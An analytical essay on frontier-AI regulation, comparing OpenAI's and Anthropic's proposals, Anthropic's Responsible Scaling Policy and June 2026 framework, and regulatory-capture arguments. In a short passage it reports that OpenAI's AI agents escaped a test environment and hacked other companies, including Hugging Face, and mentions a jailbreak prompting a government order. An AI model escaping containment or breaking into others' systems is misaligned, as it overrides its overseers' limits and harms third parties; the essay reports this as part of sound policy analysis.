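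Lehane also extended reverse federalism, writing that until Congress acts, states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that "mirror one another". He said these laws should all require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against "mission creep" into national security or highly technical reviews. A state that tried to set its own limit on the risk of AI-assisted weapons would probably exceed the role he described.

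In the same post, Lehane hoped CAISI would help prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward". But the blueprint relies on such accountability whenever a developer rejects CAISI's advice.

By September, the debate had moved from releases to the pace of development. Altman supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability". Altman said older company policies had focused on releasing finished models and did not cover their development. The CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint has the same limitation, although the periodic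 outside assessments would partly make up for it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), then proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

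A limit on perplexity would be further from a risk threshold than the capability thresholds that companies already use. It would not refer to any dangerous ability, and two models with the same score could have very different safeguards. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that it has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss gains from using that power more efficiently. Much of the recent progress seems to come from such gains.

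On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI that is vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

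These two principles do not specify who would choose the limits or judge the safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits. Such an agreement would be consistent with the blueprint's warning against leaving the pace of development to "any one lab", but not with the next sentence, that these choices should be made "through democratic processes".

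In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if an outside body must agree before a limit is raised, but about right if the companies can raise the limits whenever they feel confident enough.

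## Anthropic's proposals for government power to block models

Anthropic now asks for more direct government power over frontier models than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. In June 2026, it proposed that a government agency be able to fine developers, halt their new releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One limit it suggests for this power is that the agency could act only after the developer or an outside evaluator had found a "significant risk", and not on its own judgement of how dangerous a model is.

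### From company policy to proposed law

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic hoped the RSP would offer "useful inspiration to policymakers". In version 2, Anthropic hoped the policy might "inform regulators about possible best practices".

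The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave governments almost no part in the company's decisions. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, chose its own capability thresholds, and promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It mentioned consulting "governmental authorities" only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project, in which it might want to loosen its restrictions.

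In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It presented policies like the RSP as a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. Companies would have to publish such policies, and someone would have to verify that their statements were accurate. Anthropic recognised that this would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak policy and comply with it. It suggested that regulators could either name the dangers each policy had to address and leave the details to companies, or "simply specify the standards an RSP must meet". Under the second option, a regulator could set a limit on risk. Anthropic did not choose between the options and wrote that it was uncertain about the exact mechanism.

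Anthropic's next proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), was narrower. It would require the largest developers to publish a plan for handling "unreasonable risk" and a system card summarising each model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but no official would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic warned that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. This is a good objection to writing particular tests into law but a weaker one to setting a risk threshold, since a limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe can stay the same while the methods of estimating it improve.

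In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the caution of those years. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written too early might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with the RSP, where a fixed list of requirements could lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turned out to matter little. Correcting such a list may take years once it is law, compared with weeks when it is a company's own policy.

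By June 2026 he thought "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. The eighteen months Anthropic had given governments in 2024 had run out in about April.

### The collective-action argument

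Anthropic had rewritten the RSP four months before the essay because part of its original plan had failed. It had expected that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous capability threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) instead described a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Governments had also moved slowly.

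Version 3 also contains a new argument for industry-wide rules. As set out in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the frontier developers do, not on one company's models alone.
2. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
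3. The world could therefore end up less safe than if the careful developer had not paused.
4. A company should promise on its own only what it can do regardless of its rivals, and should seek the remaining safeguards through measures that apply to everyone.

Anthropic adds in its announcement that a single company may be unable to provide some of these safeguards at any price. It cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

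The claim that a pause could make the world less safe is doubtful. It assumes that rivals would carry on regardless and that the company considering a pause is more careful than they are, which every developer can believe about itself. Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real. But they point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to help solve the problem.

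Anthropic took a stricter view in 2023. In a footnote to its first RSP, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own, and that judging itself against those companies could start a "race to the bottom". The Frontier Model Forum later gave a similar warning about "risk creep".

Version 3, which dropped the earlier promise to pause, contains some protection against this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, the argument that pausing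 would let a careless rival get ahead would not apply.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that what Anthropic would do could differ from what it wanted every developer to do, but thought the company should be trying very hard to do at least what it believed the law should require of all developers. Williams and Freund argued that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it. In March 2026 they judged that its efforts lagged behind what its own reasoning implied.

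In Version 3, Anthropic recommends regulation that requires a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability to make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Because companies will disagree about what counts as a good argument, Anthropic says it would "likely" be best for third parties to decide which developers must make one and "which such arguments are adequate". The third parties could be national regulators or, in the shorter term, auditors or standards bodies whose authority companies accept voluntarily.

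A regulator with this power would approve or reject each developer's case that its model is safe. Its decisions would gradually show how much risk it was willing to accept, even if it published no numerical threshold in advance. The developer would also bear the burden of proof, so the regulator could reject a case as too weak if the evidence about biological weapons remained ambiguous.

### What the June 2026 framework would require

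Anthropic (2026) turned its general position into a legislative proposal in the *Advanced AI Framework*, published with Amodei's essay on June 10. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Mowshowitz, however, called the duties on developers "not ambitious obligations" in his newsletter *AI #173*. Both descriptions are fair, because the power to block a model would be new, but most of the duties extend existing state laws.

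The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the rules would cover. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt even if its model were just as dangerous. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria every year, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

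Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that they had followed it. They would publish a system card when they released a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. They would report serious safety incidents to the agency within 15 days.

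The developer would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used internally. The report would describe what the models can do, how those abilities could lead to harm, and what safeguards are in place. The developer would then assess the remaining risk in each of the four categories. It could remove sensitive details, but a reader of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had read the full version.

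Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would receive the unredacted reports and access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. This would go further than the annual compliance audit in OpenAI's blueprint.

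Developers would have an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from public money or a common industry fund.

Whatever else a legislature chooses, Anthropic wants companies that fail to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents to face penalties that scale with their global revenue. It also wants a ban on materially misleading statements and protection for whistleblowers.

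Anthropic differs sharply from OpenAI on state laws. It says Congress should not preempt them unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions that law covers. Complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

### Cabined discretion

Anthropic describes several possible ways to "block or deter" dangerous models and does not insist on one. An agency would review the published reports and evaluations and look for any of four violations:

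- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

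Anthropic then lists optional safeguards against abuse of this power. One is "cabined discretion", under which the agency may pursue remedies only for the four violations, not "based on its own assessment of risk". A legislature could leave this clause out, but the basic mechanism already ties the agency's remedies to the same list, so deleting the clause would not by itself give the agency a general power to block models it considered too dangerous. In its shorter public summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic promises regulatory authority "with teeth" and safeguards against its misuse, but does not mention this limit.

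Under cabined discretion, the government would enforce a risk limit that someone else had set. The first three violations concern procedure, and only the fourth concerns the danger itself. The fourth depends on what the developer or the evaluator considers "significant", a word Anthropic does not define. For catastrophic risk, Anthropic recommends following the definition in California's SB 53, which specifies a minimum level of harm but no probability.

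Two evaluators could examine equally dangerous models from different developers and both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. If the first evaluator considered anything above 1 in 10,000 significant and the second used 1 in 100, the agency could block the first developer's next release but not the second's. Another of Anthropic's optional safeguards would require the agency to treat equally capable models consistently, but the agency would have no standard of its own for correcting the difference.

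A numerical threshold would solve that problem. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 analysis of the RSP by the think tank IAPS, gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. Congress could write such a figure into the law or let the agency set one. The evaluator would then estimate the risk, but an elected legislature or its agency would have decided how much was too much. Anthropic leaves room for agency rules on how to implement the law but does not say that they should define "significant".

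The developer's own risk assessment is unlikely to trigger the fourth violation often, because a company that reported a significant risk of catastrophe would give the agency grounds to fine it or stop its next release. Williams and Freund mention a similar problem with the old RSP, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require costly safeguards or even a pause. Under version 3, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models pose them too. The June framework would penalize such an acknowledgment, so in practice it would rely mostly on the outside evaluator.

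Much of the proposal's strength comes from the evaluator's independence. Because a finding by either party is enough, an evaluator could expose a developer to a ban even if the developer objects. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give that power to any outside body, including the government's own testers.

But the framework also reverses the burden of proof in version 3 of the RSP, where Anthropic recommends that developers show that their models are safe enough. Under the fourth violation, someone has to find that the models are dangerous. In the biological "zone of ambiguity", where tests cannot show that the risk is either low or high, an evaluator might report that the risk is unknown. A third party could then reject the developer's argument as inadequate under version 3's recommendations. Under cabined discretion, the agency would have no finding to act on, and the model could stay on the market.

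An agency might recover some control by deciding which evaluators qualify. It could refuse to license organisations that treated a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe as insignificant, although a developer might then complain that the agency was setting a risk threshold indirectly. Anthropic also writes that government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace the private ones. Public officials would then judge whether a risk was significant, and the limits on the agency's discretion would matter much less.

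### The aviation comparison

In his essay, Amodei proposes to model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed. Under his proposal, developers would have to put their models through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse any release that did not meet "high standards of safety". He thinks the most powerful systems may eventually be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

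Amodei borrows testing and the power to block from aviation regulation, but not a numerical limit like the FAA's one in a billion. He writes that the government should be able to block a model if it presents "unacceptable risks", without saying how large such a risk would be. He adds that the government should judge this "in light of third-party assessment", which suggests that officials would consider the evaluator's findings and then decide for themselves. They would have much less room to do so under cabined discretion, which keeps officials' judgement within narrow limits.

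An aircraft manufacturer needs approval before its design can carry passengers, whereas Anthropic's framework does not require the evaluator to finish a review before each release. A developer could publish a system card, release the model and receive the evaluator's verdict months later. The agency could then restrict that model or stop the next one, but the released model might already have caused some harm.

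David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues. The framework weakens this objection because developers would not need permission to proceed unless the agency had already found a violation. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that Amodei defended Anthropic's approach on social media in August. Kahn also countered Sacks, arguing that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

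### The danger of state power

Anthropic wants to limit the agency's power because it fears governments as well as companies. Amodei argues that powerful AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy", for example by letting a government run a drone army that would obey unlawful orders. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it, and wants checks on both. An official who could block any model by calling it too dangerous might use that power to punish a company that criticised the government or to help a competitor. Amodei therefore wants to limit this power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

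On June 12, two days after the essay, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the company responded by disabling the models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order was the first time the administration had required an AI company to restrict access to a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

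Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models. Dean Ball's essay *Leviathan Waking* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the testing section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Commerce Department then told Anthropic that it needed such a licence under a different law.

Anthropic said the government had acted because of "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. In a statement quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic did not think the order met that description.

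The episode supports Amodei's fear of arbitrary decisions, but it gives weaker support to cabined discretion. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, so a rule that let a new AI agency act on only four violations would not have stopped the department. Congress would have to restrict the older powers as well. Otherwise the agency with the most expertise in AI risk would be forbidden to use its judgement, while other officials could still block a model on broad national security grounds. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* makes the related argument that improvised export orders are worse than the formal approval system that many people in the industry dread.

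Some of Anthropic's other suggested safeguards would restrain a biased agency while leaving the decision with it. The agency might have to sue, and a court would examine its evidence before imposing a remedy. In an emergency, the agency could act at once, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could also challenge decisions in an expedited review. A legislature could adopt these protections and still let the agency assess risk itself. Judges could then reject politically motivated decisions, and private evaluators would not need to choose the threshold.

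An evaluator may also lack information that a government has. If intelligence officials learned that a well-funded group was recruiting biologists to make a weapon, the expected harm from a model that helps with such work would rise, even though the model had not changed. The framework recommends that governments and developers share such intelligence, but if the evaluator never saw it, or saw it and still considered the risk insignificant, the agency could not act on what its own government knew.

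A simpler, democratic objection is that elected leaders should decide when AI needs more aggressive regulation. The technology blog Daring Fireball makes this argument in *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It quotes Amodei's warning that such regulation might one day be required and replies that it is "obviously not the place of Anthropic (or OpenAI or Google)" to judge when that day has come. Anthropic accepts part of this on its *Policy* page, where it writes that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe". Under cabined discretion, companies would share that decision with unelected evaluators.

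## The case for and against taking the calls at face value

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all asked for some government role in frontier AI, and observers disagree about why. Some take the companies at their word. Others regard the calls as talk that commits the companies to nothing, as an attempt to write their own rules, or as a way to burden smaller rivals by exaggerating the danger. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. A company's motives don't determine whether its proposed rules are good, since a self-interested company can still propose a useful law.

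### The calls are sincere

If the calls are sincere, company leaders believe the danger is real and would accept limits, but they fear losing ground to less careful rivals if they slow down alone, so they want a rule that binds everyone.

The companies' own staff made this argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies officially endorsed it. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman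 told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

The number of signatures is some evidence of sincerity. Many of the employees who signed presumably own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. But they asked for tools that could slow development if necessary, which is a much smaller request than a limit on risk. The signatories also disagree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

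Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, which is its main weakness. Until a rule exists, companies that would gladly slow down if their rivals did keep going and blame the competition, and so do companies that would never slow down.

Competition does not rule out every pause, either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. A short pause after a security breach sets a company back much less than an open-ended slowdown, so this doesn't refute the argument about competition, but it does suggest that companies can do more alone than the argument implies.

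### The calls are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Listeners learn little from such a statement, because an insincere speaker could make it just as easily.

One argument that the calls are empty talk is that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a company that asks a government for a numerical limit can expect not to get one soon. In the meantime, the company appears responsible and has an excuse for not setting a strict limit itself, since it has said that the choice belongs to someone else.

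Collman, Rogero and Brewer provide some of the evidence for this view in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated from December 2023 to March 2025. In these frameworks, no company stated how much remaining risk it considered acceptable or described a process for estimating that risk as a probability.

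The three suspect that this was deliberate. They think an honest estimate would show an unacceptable level of risk, which would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether the companies should exist. They also point to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. By March 2025, it had removed that promise, though it still promised to pause if its safeguards fell short. A company that seriously expected to stop work for months would need to plan its finances for it.

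The Frontier Model Forum gives a more innocent explanation for the missing numbers, which is that developers lack the data to calculate them. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires people to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess". They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Their reply is persuasive about limits that companies set for themselves, because a company that releases a model has already decided that the risk is acceptable and could say roughly how high it thinks the risk is.

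But making these calls sometimes has drawbacks for a company. A White House adviser publicly attacked Anthropic for supporting regulation, and Axios expected the company's June 2026 proposal to attract new accusations of self-interest. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for that proposal and for a separate plan on job losses. If a company publishes a detailed request and later opposes a similar bill, legislators can use the request against it.

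Some of the calls are also for measures that governments could already carry out. An agency would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before fining a developer for failing to publish a risk report. The criticism that the calls are empty talk therefore applies much more to the Frontier Model Forum's reference to "democratic decision-making" than to Anthropic's draft law.

### The companies want to write the rules

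A regulated company that drafts its own standard has a reason to choose one it can already meet. Political scientists and economists study this problem as part of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep out new competitors.

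Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more broadly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A weak law therefore counts as capture if lobbying made it weak, but a law that an industry wanted does not count if it also serves the public.

Several features of AI make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), lists rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and how much more those companies know than their regulators. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge seek advice from experts, many of whom work for the regulated companies. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, this can happen without anyone being corrupt.

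In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, academia and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Some worried that companies' voluntary policies, including Anthropic's RSP, were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because they would avoid new costs while their competitors would have to meet the same standard.

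Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) applies this argument to Amodei's June essay. Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews under its RSP, so a law that required them of all developers would cost it little extra.

The same suspicion applies to the other companies. OpenAI's blueprint would still leave each release decision to the developer. Pachocki's proposal to compare models by perplexity would have companies use a metric that one of them had chosen. Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that industry metrics can be misleading proxies for harm. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would give companies the most control, because they would write the standards themselves without government oversight.

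Wei and colleagues give the best reasons not to treat all this as proof of capture. Regulators need companies' technical knowledge, so some industry influence is inevitable and desirable. Most of their interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. A standard that a company already meets can also protect the public, because it stops that company from lowering its standards later and forces less careful developers to improve.

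Vague drafting does not prove company influence. Anthropic left "significant risk" undefined in its framework, but California's legislators also set no minimum probability for "material risk" in SB 53. To show that a company had weakened a law, a critic would need evidence of what legislators intended before the company intervened, such as an earlier draft.

Research on regulatory capture suggests that companies push to weaken rules more often than to make them too strict. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it conflicts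 with the national interest. The study counted only what appeared in the press, so it cannot show how often capture succeeds.

### The companies exaggerate danger to burden smaller rivals

The opposite worry became a public dispute in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). On October 14, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

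According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

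Amodei's point about customers is weaker than his point about the exemption. Most startups that pay for Anthropic's models build products with them, so a law could leave those companies alone and still burden the few that train competing models. By contrast, a company trying to suppress small developers would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

The dispute resumed in August 2026. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

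In a post on X addressed to Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He gave three examples:

- Anthropic objected to the lower exemption threshold in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.
- It wants more rigorous government tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.
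- It would implement *Pacing the Frontier* by slowing the very best models while letting others catch up.

Kahn reported that Sacks responded to the post by saying a new regulator would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. In Sacks's view, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks's accusation combines two claims that need separate evidence, namely that the rules would hurt smaller rivals and that the companies exaggerate the danger.

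The first claim is strongest for medium-sized developers and for those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Fudan University expects mandatory tests to burden startups, universities and open-source developers, but it bases this on Amodei's essay, which mentions only a compute threshold. The framework published with the essay would also exempt developers below both its revenue and research spending limits, including most of the groups Fudan names.

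A developer just above those limits would be covered, and compliance could take a larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Kahn. Open-weight developers would also find it harder to obey an order to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic could switch off access to its model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted by Willison, but its framework could still be harder on those models than on Anthropic's own.

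Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that AI companies were using regulation to keep out competitors. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument about small startups. The other said that developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had no market to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date.

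Kahn accepts that large companies can comply with regulation more easily, but doesn't think this is a good reason to avoid it. He writes that food safety rules also favour large restaurant chains, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Sacks's claim of exaggeration has become harder to defend since he made it. Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure with outside victims.

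Fudan University points to a more awkward case for Anthropic. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company argued that the capability at issue was "widely available from other models", including one of OpenAI's. Anthropic could have argued this because it plays up the danger of AI in general and plays down the danger of its own products, or because it had judged this particular weakness correctly.

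The same law can also have both sincere and self-interested supporters. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The theory is named after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A company could belong to both groups if its staff fear AI and its shareholders profit from regulation.

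The accusers may also have their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors can lose money if regulation slows the companies they own. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* recommends being equally sceptical of corporations that support regulation and those that oppose it. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. Such interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that Sacks was wrong.

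### What each explanation predicts

Since motives are hard to observe, a better test is what each explanation predicts about the companies' behaviour.

| Explanation | How exact are the requests? | Which bills does the company back? | What does it give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Exact enough to enact, including who decides and what happens when a developer exceeds the limit | Strict bills that also bind its rivals, even if others drafted them | Things it can give up without falling behind, such as secrecy about its risk estimates, and more once rivals face the same rule |
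| Cheap talk | Broad principles, with no number, agency or date | Few that are both strict and likely to pass | Nothing costly |
| Writing the rules | Exact about duties it already performs, vague about how much risk is too much | Bills that resemble its own policies, while it tries to weaken or preempt stricter ones | Only the freedom to do less than it does now |
| Burdening rivals | Exact about expensive tests or licences that apply to many developers | Bills with high fixed costs and few exemptions | Compliance costs that it can bear more easily than its rivals |

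If a company calls for a risk threshold without proposing a number, that is weak evidence that the call is insincere, because a sincere company might also be unable to calculate one. The evidence is stronger if the company leaves out details that need no new science, such as which agency should decide and whether that agency could stop a release.

Sincerity and rule-writing are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that a company will support a law modelled on its own safety policy. Their predictions differ when a bill would require the company to do more than it already does. A sincere company should support the bill if it is well designed and binds rivals equally, while a company that wants to write its own rules should try to remove the extra requirements.

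The company's public position may not show which it is doing. Wei and colleagues found that many companies support AI regulation much more in public than in private. Amendments and lobbying records are therefore better evidence than endorsements, especially endorsements made after a bill was likely to pass.

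## How specific the calls are

None of the companies' proposals specifies how likely a catastrophe has to be before a model is too dangerous to release. Some are exact about other things, such as the size of the harm, the evidence and the penalties.

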